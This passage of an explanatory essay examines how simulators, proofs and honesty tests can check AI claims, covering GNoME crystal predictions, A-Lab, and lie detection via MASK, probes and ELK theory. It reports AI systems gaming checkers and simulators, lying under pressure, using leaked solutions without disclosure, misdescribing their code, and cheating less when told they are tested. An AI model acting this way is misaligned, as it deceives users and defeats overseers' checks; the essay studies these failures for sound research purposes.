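DFT could easily put a crystal near the stability limit on the wrong side of it. The current GNoME release accepts crystals whose energy is within 1 millielectronvolt per atom of that limit. *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (Aduru, 2026) cites an earlier comparison with experiments on 646 reactions, in which the version of DFT used for GNoME's verdicts was off by an average of 70 millielectronvolts per atom.

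Aduru examined how using a different version of DFT affects which crystals are classified as stable. GNoME's team had recalculated 139,541 of the crystals with a version called r²SCAN, which approximates the interactions between electrons differently. About 13% of these crystals changed classification from stable to unstable. The share depended heavily on chemistry. It was 4.0% for one group of four-element metallic compounds and 30.7% for a group of oxides containing metals such as iron or nickel.

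Aduru measures how often two methods disagree but does not determine which is right, so these percentages are not error rates. The team also chose which crystals to recalculate, so the 13% may not apply to the rest. Both methods are versions of DFT, so they are not fully independent, and the crystals that passed both may share an error that neither method detects.

The pattern of disagreement can still help a laboratory choose which crystals to recalculate first. If it could recalculate only 20% of them, choosing at random would find about 20% of the disagreements. Choosing those closest to the stability limit would find 40.4%, and considering their chemistry as well would find 45.8%.

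Other critics found a weakness that a better DFT method would not fix. Some GNoME crystals contain two very similar elements, such as zirconium and hafnium, each in its own fixed positions. If swapping the two barely changes the crystal's energy, heat will shuffle them, and the orderly crystal in the database won't exist as described. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) reports that the arrangements were interchangeable below room temperature in 18 of 23 GNoME crystals and in none of 10 crystals known from experiments. The 23 came from entries that had already failed a plausibility test, so the share in the whole database is probably lower.

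GNoME's proposals also lie mostly where there are few measurements. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) found that only 3.6% of a sample of 5,000 published GNoME crystals used a combination of elements that appears in an experimental database's records since 1980. The sample was curated, so the figure for all of GNoME's output could be higher. A discovery system is supposed to find new combinations, but these are also where there is least evidence that DFT is accurate.

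Experiments have confirmed some of the crystals. The 2023 paper counted 736 that other researchers had made independently, and *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found 17 made recently. Nobody has tried to make most of the others, so these small numbers don't show that the other predictions are wrong.

### When AI also reads the measurements

Making a material shows that it can exist only if the product is identified correctly. In 2023, Gerbrand Ceder's team reported that its robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made dozens of new inorganic compounds. The lab's software identified them from their X-ray diffraction patterns, which form when X-rays scatter off a crystal. The chemist Robert Palgrave and others questioned whether the software had identified the compounds correctly and whether they were new.

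One researcher told Chemistry World that it still took a knowledgeable human to work out what the laboratory had made. Ceder argued that additional data confirmed the results. He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The original team carried out this reanalysis, though outside reviewers assessed it.

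Most of the identifications survived, but the dispute shows that a physical experiment is not automatically an independent check. If an AI predicts a compound and related software determines whether the sample contains it, an error in the software can falsely confirm the prediction. The removed compound is the simplest example of a check that wasn't independent, because the system had already been exposed to the answer.

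People can test whether an AI has merely learned a simulator by asking it about cases where measurements have shown the simulator to be wrong. In the fusion experiments, for example, neutron production peaks later than in the simulations. An AI trained only on those simulations would probably predict the earlier peak. If an AI predicted the measured time for experiments whose results it had never seen, it would have learned something that the simulator doesn't include. This test works only where somebody has already found an error in the simulator.

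### Designs that profit from the simulator's errors

Searching for good designs can make the AI and the simulator dependent, even if they started out independent. Suppose an AI looks for a bracket that can carry more weight. The true strengths of the brackets it considers have a standard deviation of 4%, and the simulator's errors across these brackets have a standard deviation of 3%. If both follow bell curves and are independent, the simulated strengths have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5%.

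The AI simulates many brackets and picks the strongest. Some of the winner's apparent advantage is real and some is luck with the simulator's errors. On average, the luck makes up 3²/5², or 36%, of the total:

| Brackets tried | Simulated advantage over the average | Real advantage | Due to simulator error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 16.2% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 100,000 | 21.9% | 14.0% | 7.9% |

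As the AI tries more designs, the real strength of the best one keeps increasing, but the AI's claim about that strength becomes less accurate. If it says that the best of 1,000 brackets is 16.2% stronger than average, rerunning the same simulator will confirm this every time. A second simulator with independent errors would give 10.4% on average, which would expose the exaggeration.

Real simulators can be worse than this, because their errors needn't follow a bell curve. A program may be accurate for almost every design and very wrong for a few strange ones, and a thorough search will find those few. When Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming and walking creatures in 1994, he warned that evolution would exploit any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors. In a later experiment, creatures evolved to push parts of their bodies into the floor between time steps. The program then forced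 them back out, which gave them free energy to move.

Reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards, produces similar results. In OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a world simulated with MuJoCo. The hiders learned to exploit the contact physics to push ramps out of the playing area. The seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. MuJoCo is a respected program, and the same flaws might never matter in a simulation of a box on a desk, because no agent would be searching for them.

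In a more recent case from mathematics, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs to raise a score (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). It sometimes scored well by exploiting the program that checked its answers. For example, if the checker tested a condition only at a grid of points, AlphaEvolve could find an answer that met the condition at those points but broke it in between. Physics simulators that divide space into cells also have this kind of gap.

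This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone. Ding and colleagues describe the same effect in AI systems that write research papers and are selected by an AI reviewer. The writer is trained to produce whatever the reviewer rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

The best defence is to keep a separate simulator, or some measurements, out of the search and use them only on the final design. If the AI learns the result and searches again, the separate simulator gradually becomes part of the search. People can also rerun the winning design on a finer grid, since an advantage that disappears with smaller cells came from numerical error. Another AI can look for impossible results, such as a creature that gains energy from nothing, so that programmers can fix the flaws before anyone uses the simulator to test real claims.

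### What a machine-checked proof adds

A mathematical proof can remove some of the doubt about a program that an AI wrote. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, with help from the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Work like this used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

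The work started from fuzz testing, which runs a program on a huge number of varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude instead proved that 239 test programs built from these libraries would finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and violations of assertions, the conditions that the programmers had said must hold. The proof checker Rocq confirmed each proof.

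Independence matters much less here, because Rocq would have rejected a proof with a mistake in it, whoever wrote it and however convincing it sounded. People still have to trust Rocq's small central program and the statement it checked, but not Claude's reasoning.

Mistakes can remain in the statement being proved. These proofs assume a single-threaded program on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries, or show that the output is correct when the libraries don't crash. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right model and deciding what to prove. If an AI writes both the statement and the proof, someone else should check that the statement means what people think it means.

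For a simulator, the useful thing to prove would be that it solves its equations accurately. Take the heated rod again, with a length of 1 and both ends held at zero temperature. The equation is −T″ = q. For the standard second-order method with cells of size h, and ignoring rounding, mathematicians can prove that

error ≤ (h²/96) × M,

where M is the largest size of the fourth derivative of T. Proving that an AI-written program follows this method, and including the effect of rounding, would guarantee its accuracy for every heating pattern with a known M. Tests with manufactured solutions cover only the patterns that somebody tried.

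But the equation assumes that heat leaves the rod only through its ends. If air also cools the sides, the real rod might follow −T″ + 4T = q instead. With uniform heating of q = 1, the program correctly solves its equation and gives a temperature of 0.125 in the middle. The real rod reaches only 0.088, so the program's figure is 42% too high. The proof contains no mistake, because it doesn't refer to the air around the rod.

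To find the missing term, someone has to measure the rod or know from other measurements that rods lose heat through their sides. More work on the proof would not reveal it. Similarly, engineers could have proved that Boeing's program evaluated Crater's formula perfectly without learning whether the formula held for large pieces of foam.

The proof makes a measurement more informative. If a thermometer reads 0.088 where an unproved program gives 0.125, the fault could be in the code, the equation, the inputs or the thermometer. A proof that covers the calculation rules out the code, so engineers can look instead at how the rod loses heat.

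## How can a lie be told from an honest mistake?

Even a well-validated simulator whose errors are independent of the AI's can show only that an answer is false, not that the AI lied. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with two honest football referees who each make a false call. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and he repeats their mistake when they wrongly report a player offside. The other has linesmen who are always right, but he thinks somebody has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report.

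An AI can make the same two kinds of mistake about a box on a desk. The picture may not show that one end of the box is heavier, or the AI may misjudge the distance to the edge. People have to rule out both before calling a false answer a lie. They also have to check the true answers for lies, like the one Ibbieta told about the cemetery.

### When a false answer must be dishonest

Honest mistakes become impossible for some AIs under Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 4.1, which equates honesty with truthfulness for an AI that is capable and well informed enough. The conditions are demanding:

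- What the AI observes must settle the answer. For any observations that can occur, one answer must be the most likely, and it must almost always be right.
- The AI must perform almost optimally under any change to its environment. If a weather station's wind gauge jams, for example, the AI must stop relying on it.
- The best way to answer must depend on what the world is like, and the answer must not change the facts that determine its score.
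- The AI must describe the world with the same variables as the people asking, and must not be mistaken about what it observes.

The proof uses an earlier result by two members of the team, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They showed that an AI that performs almost optimally under every such change must have learned an almost exact causal model of its environment. If the observations settle the answer, an exact model assigns that answer a probability of 1. As the AI's model approaches the exact one, the probability it assigns to the true answer must eventually pass 50%. From then on, the true answer is the AI's best guess, so it must state that answer to be honest.

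The theorem also implies that if its conditions hold and the AI's answer is false, the answer was not the AI's best guess and so was dishonest. But applying this requires separate evidence that the AI could have answered correctly, such as its record on similar questions where it had no reason to lie. Without that evidence, a false answer could just as well mean that the AI isn't capable enough for the theorem to apply.

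No real AI fully meets these conditions. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, did worse than guessing on scenes next to the tipping point, so a false answer there says almost nothing about its honesty. In practice the inference is a matter of degree. Suppose checkers think there is a 5% chance that an AI will lie about a yes-or-no question by giving the opposite of its best guess. If its best guesses are right 98% of the time, the probability that a false answer is a lie is

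(0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 72%.

If its best guesses are right only 80% of the time, the figure falls to 17%.

A simulator can help show whether the AI had enough information to answer correctly. Investigators can simulate many boxes that would look identical in the picture but have their weight in different places. If all of them fall, the picture gives enough information to predict the fall. If some stay, it doesn't, and an AI that answers wrongly may have made an honest mistake.

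### Asking with and without pressure

The most common test of honesty is to ask the AI the same question twice, once neutrally and once in a situation that rewards a false answer. If the AI answers the neutral version correctly, it probably has the ability to answer the question, so a false answer to the other version is unlikely to come from ignorance.

For the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues wrote prompts that pressure a model to misstate a fact, for example by asking it to write a press statement that would look better with a false figure. They then asked the model about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no questions, they added two indirect questions to check whether the model's other answers fitted its stated view. If the neutral answers conflicted, they treated the model as having no belief about the fact and did not count its pressured answer as a lie. They also left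 out prompts that claimed to present new evidence, because these might change what the model believed.

In their main comparison of ten models in early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that the share of prompts that produced a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores matched human labels on 86.4% of 150 sampled examples. As another check, they asked GPT-4o after each answer whether it had been honest, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its replies matched their verdicts 83.6% of the time.

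Many newer models do much better. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only about 45% for Meta's Code World Model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Teams may differ in how they count evasive answers, so small differences between their scores mean little.

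Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model had a lower honesty rate than the company's other models since Mythos Preview. When instructed to, Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write, for example, that the moon landing was faked. It wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false but that the request was "low-harm". This rules out an honest mistake more directly than a neutral question could, because the model acknowledged the falsehood while preparing its answer.

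Such answers may not all be lies, since lying also requires intending somebody to believe the statement. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested the AI judge Jev on MASK's answers. In one part of the benchmark, a model continues a draft that already contains a falsehood, such as the claim that George Washington Carver invented peanut butter. Jev flagged 13 answers in this part that were not lies according to the reference labels. In 11 of them, the model had continued the user's draft, and the reference judge ruled that it had not committed itself to the claim. People could reasonably disagree about these cases too.

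A high score for honesty under pressure may not predict honesty elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran MASK on 12 models and found no significant relationship between their scores and how well they played the impostor in a game of deception. But with only 12 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.6 to be significant, and success as an impostor depends on skill as well as willingness to deceive.

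Checkers can run the same kind of test on physical predictions by showing the AI a simulated box and asking whether it will fall. In the pressured version, the AI works for a furniture shop whose manager wants customers to hear that nothing ever falls off the shop's desks. A simulator such as MuJoCo supplies the true answer, and each scene can be new, so the AI can't have memorised it.

### Forty answers that turned false

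Suppose an AI correctly answers yes-or-no questions about 190 boxes under neutral prompts. Under pressure, 40 of these answers turn false. Before blaming the pressure, the checkers repeat the neutral prompts, because some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. On the rerun, 8 answers turn false. The excess is

40/190 − 8/190 = 21.1% − 4.2% ≈ 17 percentage points.

With 190 questions, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole excess. If the pressured answers contain as many random errors as the rerun, the pressured prompt caused about 32 of the 40 changes. The checkers can't tell which 32, so they have stronger evidence about the AI's general behaviour than about any one answer.

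The prompt might also have caused false answers without causing lies:

| Another explanation | How it could happen | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | A long story about the shop makes the AI look less carefully at the picture | Use an equally long story that puts pressure on the AI to give the true answer |
| A change of mind | The manager's confidence persuades the AI that the desks have raised edges | Remove anything that could count as evidence about the desks |
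| No real assertion | The AI takes the task to be writing an advertisement or a character's lines | Have it advise a customer who will rely on the answer |
| A scoring error | The judge misreads "it should be fine" | Require a one-word answer |

Suppose the checkers try the story with pressure towards the true answer, and 14 of the 190 answers turn false. That suggests distraction and random error account for about 14 of the original 40 false answers. The remaining 26, or about 14% of the questions, depend on which answer the manager wants. The AI might still have changed its mind, so the checkers should ask it again once the pressure is gone. If it immediately returns to the right answer, a lasting change of mind is unlikely.

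Suppose also that the AI was consistently wrong about 10 other boxes under neutral prompts, and that 4 of those answers became correct under pressure. The AI may have been contradicting its beliefs in those 4 cases too, even though comparing its answers only with MuJoCo's results would show an improvement.

The test can also miss lies, because an AI may behave better when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 had a cheating rate of 34% on a programming task. Adding a line to say that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour cut the rate to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it measured cheating rather than lying. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points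 out that Anthropic reports how often its newest model treats a situation as a test, but gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour.

### Comparing what an AI says with what it does

A belief should also affect what an AI does. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should send a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital. If an AI says one thing but acts on another, its actions may reveal what it believes.

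Suppose an AI tells a customer that a new alloy is as stiff as steel, at 200 gigapascals. Someone then asks it to design a beam from this alloy, 3 metres long and 50 millimetres wide, that sags exactly 2 millimetres under 2 kilonewtons. At 200 gigapascals, the beam should be 88 millimetres high, but the AI chooses 110. A beam of that height sags 2 millimetres only if the stiffness is about 101 gigapascals. So the AI may believe that the alloy is about half as stiff as it told the customer.

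The AI may also have added a safety margin, as many engineers would. The request should therefore say "exactly", and the scoring should penalize a beam that sags too little as much as one that sags too much.

Costs matter in the same way when the choice is between two actions. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20% chance that a box will fall, so its honest best guess is "stay". If tying the box down costs €1 and a fall would cost €10, the AI should still tie it down, since the expected loss from a fall is €2, and doing so is consistent with its answer. If tying the box down costs €5 instead, it is worth doing only when the chance of a fall is above 50%, so an AI that says "stay" and then pays the €5 is acting as if it believes the box will probably fall.

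Such mismatches have occurred in programming. When peralice looked more closely at Fable 5.2's solutions, peralice found that the model had claimed to use numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the differences mattered to how the solutions worked. Checking the code was enough to show that the claims were false. Because the model had written the code, ignorance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a physical prediction, though a model can also describe its code wrongly by mistake.

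Comparing a model's words with its actions can also catch omissions, which MASK doesn't measure. Anthropic gave its models programming tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the files. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

An AI may be able to do something without being able to describe it, just as a cyclist may be unable to explain how to balance. So an AI that gives a false explanation of its own correct design isn't necessarily lying. The false explanation is stronger evidence of dishonesty if the AI gives the right one whenever it has no reason to give a false one.

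### Reading beliefs from inside the network

Researchers can also look for the belief inside the model. As a neural network processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability.

A simulator can supply the labels for training a probe. Researchers show the AI thousands of simulated boxes, record its activations, and label each case "fall" or "stay" from the simulator's result. They then apply the probe to the AI's activations when the AI is under pressure. If the probe indicates "stay" while the AI answers "fall", the AI may have predicted "stay" and misreported it.

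In 2023, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. They trained probes on the models' activations for prompts with Alice and applied them to prompts with Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. So the models still seemed to represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. The right answer may be easier to find in these models than in one that learned to deceive by itself, since they only had to learn to react to a name.

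A probe answers one fixed question, so in December 2025 Karvonen, Chua and colleagues presented a more flexible tool, the activation oracle. This is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary language. The oracles could sometimes recover information that the other model had learned in training but that wasn't in its prompt. Anthropic's System Card describes a related tool that turns activations into written explanations. Investigators used it to find cases in which Mythos 5.1 made something up while its activations represented the statement as fabricated. They mostly examined conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, so these cases don't show how often the model does this.

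Fluent explanations can be wrong. To test an oracle that produces them, researchers can ask it about facts that a simulator has recorded, such as how far a box extends beyond a desk, and count its mistakes.

Levinstein and Herrmann raised a more basic objection in their 2023 paper *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They tested probes that seemed to separate true statements from false ones on the same kinds of statements with a "not" added, and the probes did little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that a probe trained on true and false statements may learn any property that happens to go with truth in the training examples, such as being widely believed. They claimed that nobody had a reliable way to measure language models' beliefs, not that the models have none.

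A group led by Lennart Bürger answered part of this objection in 2024. They found that a model's activations represent truth in two ways, one of which reverses when a sentence contains a negation. Probes trained only on positive statements had mixed the two. A detector that separated them worked on both kinds of statement, with an accuracy of about 94%. This explains why the earlier probes failed on negation, but it doesn't show how to rule out every other property that correlates with truth.

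Simulators can rule out some of these properties. A heavy block and a light one with the same friction coefficient start to slide at the same slope angle, but many people expect the heavy one to slide sooner. A probe that tracks popular opinion instead of the physics would go wrong on such scenes.

But a probe that always agrees with the simulator may not be reading a belief either. The AI's activations might contain the position of the box and the edge of the desk, and the probe could work out the result from these even if the AI never did. Researchers can check this on scenes that the AI consistently gets wrong under neutral prompts. A probe that matches the AI's wrong answers there is probably tracking what the AI believes, while one that matches the simulator is probably tracking something about the scene.

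Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed standards for calling an internal state a belief. The state should be accurate and coherent, it should work across subjects, and the model should use it. Researchers can test the last standard by changing the state and checking whether the model's answers change. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) similarly shifted the activations of Llama-3.3-70B in a direction associated with honesty, which raised the model's MASK score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%.

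*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) edited the weights of a small Llama model. When the model was instructed to lie, the edit raised its share of correct answers from 32% to 92%. The researchers used none of the test questions to build the edit, so the model must already have known most of the answers.

In the same paper, edits built from examples of lies told under orders reduced lying by an average of 13.5 percentage points across five small models. Edits built from falsehoods presented as mistakes reduced it by 18.3 points, and edits built from true statements had almost no effect. The edited weights therefore seem to help the models write falsehoods of any kind. Although the falsehoods presented as mistakes were not errors the models believed, a detector trained on examples of lies might still react to falsehood in general rather than to dishonesty.

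### Worlds that exist only in a simulator

In tests on real physics, the simulator may be wrong, and the AI may have read the answer somewhere. Investigators can avoid both problems by inventing a world with its own laws. They don't have to validate the simulator against measurements, because its equations define what is true in that world. They still have to verify the program, since a bug would make the world differ from their description of it. The simulator also records every hidden variable, so they can check answers about things the AI never saw.

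In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 such worlds to test scientific reasoning. In one, the force between particles periodically reverses. Others contain invisible particles or extra dimensions. An AI chooses the starting positions and speeds of test particles, and the simulator returns their paths with a little random noise. After a limited number of rounds, the AI must explain the world's physics in words and submit a program that predicts how particles move.

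The simulator scores the program on new particles, and an AI judge compares the explanation with a guide that experts wrote. To solve a world, an AI needs a small prediction error and a nearly perfect explanation. The results for four of the eleven models were:

| Model | Average explanation score (0 to 1) | Typical prediction error | Worlds solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 50% |
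| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 36% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.10 | 14.1 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 made the best predictions, but Claude Opus 4.7 solved more worlds and had the highest explanation score, 0.61 to GPT-5.5's 0.59. That difference is within the margin of error, so the safer conclusion is that GPT-5.5's explanations were no better than Claude's even though its prediction error was a fifth as large. GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving with more rounds of experiments, but its explanations stopped improving after the fourth round. Wiemann and colleagues think it tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers. The judge was another Claude model and could have favoured Claude's explanations, though it rated GPT-5.5's higher when both models had fewer rounds.

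A test that compares an AI's words with its actions can mistake an honest error for a lie. If a distant invisible particle pulls everything in a simulated world to the left, an AI could predict the motion well by adding a constant leftward force to its program, without realising that the particle exists. If it then said that the world contained no hidden particles, its program would seem to contradict its words, but it would be making an honest mistake.

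Honest mistakes are common in such tests. Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures to too little experimentation, such as measuring at too few moments to notice that a force changes over time. In *PhysMent*, Chan, Jha and colleagues had seven models investigate 105 scenes in MuJoCo, some with hidden objects. The models were right between 25% and 67% of the time, and often went wrong by answering too early.

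DiscoverPhysics and PhysMent give the models no reason to lie, but investigators could add one. They could simulate a world with an invisible particle and show paths from it to two copies of an AI. One copy would see paths that pass close to the particle, and the other would see only paths so far away that the particle's pull is smaller than the noise. Investigators could check how much the particle affects each set of paths by rerunning the simulation without it. Then they would ask both copies whether the world contains anything unseen, with and without a reward for answering "no".

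The copy that saw only distant paths has no evidence of the particle, so "no" may well be its honest answer. The other copy had enough evidence. Suppose it repeatedly answers "yes" under neutral prompts, which shows that it can interpret that evidence, but answers "no" when "no" is rewarded. If it still answers "yes" when an equally distracting prompt rewards "yes", a lie is the most likely explanation for its "no".

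## Does honesty on checkable questions carry over to the rest?

Investigators can check every answer about an invented world, which they often can't do for the real one. Trainers would reward an AI whenever a trusted simulator confirms its answer, hoping that it becomes honest in general, including on questions nobody can check.

There are reasons to expect some carry-over. If an AI is rewarded for true answers, its best strategy is to give its best guess, even when that guess turns out to be wrong. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a referee whose calls an infallible video reviewer checks after each match. If the referee trusts his linesmen and is rewarded for every correct call, he should always follow them, so the reward encourages honesty. Christiano and colleagues also found carry-over plausible at first sight, because the most natural way for an AI to answer questions may be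 to say what it already understands.

But the referee has this incentive only while someone reviews his calls. Scoring rules such as the Brier score have the same limit, because they reward an honest forecast only once the outcome is known. Friedl and colleagues say this is why such rules don't solve ELK, which requires honest answers even when no reward will follow.

An AI might instead learn from the same rewards to give whatever answer the physics simulator would confirm, even when the simulator is wrong. It would then be an evaluation simulator, with the physics simulator as its evaluator.

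### When the AI can predict the simulator's mistakes

The softball from the earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose its drag coefficient is really 0.5, but the simulator uses 0.3. Engineers have compared the simulator with drops of up to 60 metres and know that its times are slightly too short. They have no measurements from greater heights, where the error is larger. The AI has learned the right coefficient from other data, and trainers reward it for matching the simulator to within some tolerance:

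| Height | True time | Simulated time | True time is longer by | Would the true time earn a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 3.08 s | 2.99 s | 3.0% | Only with the 5% tolerance |
| 60 m | 3.92 s | 3.75 s | 4.5% | Only with the 5% tolerance |
| 100 m | 5.43 s | 5.06 s | 7.3% | No, with either 1% or 5% |

If the tolerance is 1% and training includes the drops from 40 and 60 metres, an honest AI loses marks on both. Theorem 5.1 of Friedl and colleagues covers this case. They call an evaluator's mistake learnable if, given what the AI observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict E differs from the most likely truth Y:

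the y that maximises P(E = y | observations) ≠ the y that maximises P(Y = y | observations).

If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable AI becomes an evaluation simulator. A robustly capable AI by definition always chooses the best-rewarded policy, and the reward depends on matching the evaluator, so the AI gives the evaluator's answer even when it is wrong. An AI that capable must also have an accurate model of the world, so its own best guess is the truth. When the evaluator is wrong, the AI is therefore dishonest, because its answer differs from its best guess.

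The formal proof shows dishonesty only under the training conditions where the mistakes occur. It doesn't establish what the AI will say about a drop from 100 metres, though an AI that has learned to copy the simulator would presumably answer 5.06 seconds.

Unpredictable mistakes do much less harm. If a random 10% of the labels on yes-or-no questions were wrong, the true answer would still earn a reward 90% of the time, so the AI would have no reason to give the false one.

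Trainers who know about a bias can remove it from the training by correcting the simulated times before marking or leaving out the affected questions. They can also use several simulators that make different mistakes and pick one at random to mark each answer. If one of three simulators gets a yes-or-no question wrong and the AI can't tell which will mark its answer, the true answer has a two-in-three chance of a reward, so it is the better choice.

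### When the simulator is right throughout training

Suppose the trainers choose a 5% tolerance instead, as Prabhudesai and colleagues did to allow for numerical error. The true times from 40 and 60 metres now fall within the tolerance, so honest answers get full marks, as do answers copied from the simulator. Their marks would differ only at 100 metres, which the training never includes.

Theorem 5.2 says that in such a case training may still produce an evaluation simulator. (The theorem is about exact answers, but a tolerance creates the same ambiguity.) The argument has four steps:

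1. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the goals "say what is most likely true" and "say what the evaluator will mark correct" recommend the same answers there.
2. Under some other conditions, the evaluator does make mistakes, and the two goals recommend different answers.
3. An AI that pursues the evaluator's approval everywhere, with all its abilities intact, earns the highest possible reward in training.
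4. If the training method has no preference among the AIs that do this well, it may produce that one.

Friedl and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation. The AI remains just as capable under the new conditions, but it uses its abilities to pursue a goal its trainers didn't intend.

The theorem doesn't show how likely such a failure is. By a similar argument, no finite set of sums can guarantee that an AI has learned addition, because it might have learned a rule that goes wrong only for larger numbers. That doesn't make such a rule likely. Copying the evaluator is a less contrived alternative, though, because a physics simulator is a deliberately simplified description of the world, and its answers may well be easier to learn than the true ones.

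Both theorems assume that the AI and its questioners describe the world with the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Theorem 5.1 also requires most of the demanding conditions of the theorem that equates honesty with truthfulness, including near-perfect capability. Theorem 5.2 instead requires only that a capable evaluation simulator could exist.

Step 4 may not hold for a training method that prefers honest AIs for some reason other than their marks, for example because it uses probes of the AI's activations as part of the feedback. Friedl and colleagues leave such methods to future work. Their result rules out a guarantee only for methods that treat all robustly capable AIs alike.

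### Counterexamples and replies

The Alignment Research Center, which devised the SmartVault, held a contest for solutions to ELK in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* discusses the main types, one of which was to train the AI in simulation. If people could build realistic enough simulations and label them with the truth, an AI trained on many of them might keep telling the truth in the real world.

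The Alignment Research Center doubted that anyone could build a wide enough range of realistic simulations. Without that range, an AI trained only on simulations would predict the real world less well than its competitors. If trainers also used real data, the AI might answer honestly in simulations but not elsewhere. Learned simulators might be more realistic, but people would need a way to extract the knowledge in those simulators, which is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

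Another proposal was to train on a series of better and better evaluators and hope the AI extrapolates to the truth. For a physics simulator, this could mean starting with a coarse grid and refining it. The objection is that the AI may learn to imitate an evaluator that is somewhat better than any in the series but still imperfect. For example, refining the grid would not reveal a force that the simulator's equations leave out.

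Some entrants wanted to recognise the evaluation simulator by its inner workings, for example by its similarity to models that predict human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center replied that training could produce a disguised version that would pass the test and might still be simpler than an honest reporter. The same concern applies to feedback from probes.

Sam Marks proposes penalising an AI whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. For example, a robber might put up a screen showing a fake picture of the vault, a little faster on each attempt. An honest reporter says every time that the diamond is being stolen. An evaluation simulator says so too, until the robber is fast enough to put the screen up between two camera frames, and then it says the diamond is safe. But honest answers can also change abruptly, such as when a box passes its tipping point.

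One reply from the more optimistic researchers is that the standard is too strict, because a method that fails in an imaginable case may still work in practice. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes possible failures but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

Some also argue that rewards strengthen whatever computations produced the rewarded answers, rather than directly giving an AI the goal of earning rewards. If the AI mostly answered from its own understanding early in training, rewards based on usually correct labels could strengthen that habit. This is a fair objection to treating Theorem 5.1 as a forecast, since real training doesn't produce the perfectly capable AIs that the theorem describes. But if the errors in the labels were systematic, training would keep rewarding any step towards copying the simulator.

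Others expect an AI that becomes honest early in training to stay honest, because that takes only small adjustments as it learns, while switching to dishonesty would take a large one. The Alignment Research Center answers that an AI may learn an entirely new way of predicting the world. For example, it might track whole objects at first and atoms later. Learning to report honestly from the new method could be harder than learning to say what the evaluator expects.

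Some evidence supports the optimists. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite earlier work in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's mistakes. They suspect that the remaining errors are the systematic ones, which a model can copy to reduce its training loss.

### Experiments on carrying truth from easy cases to hard ones

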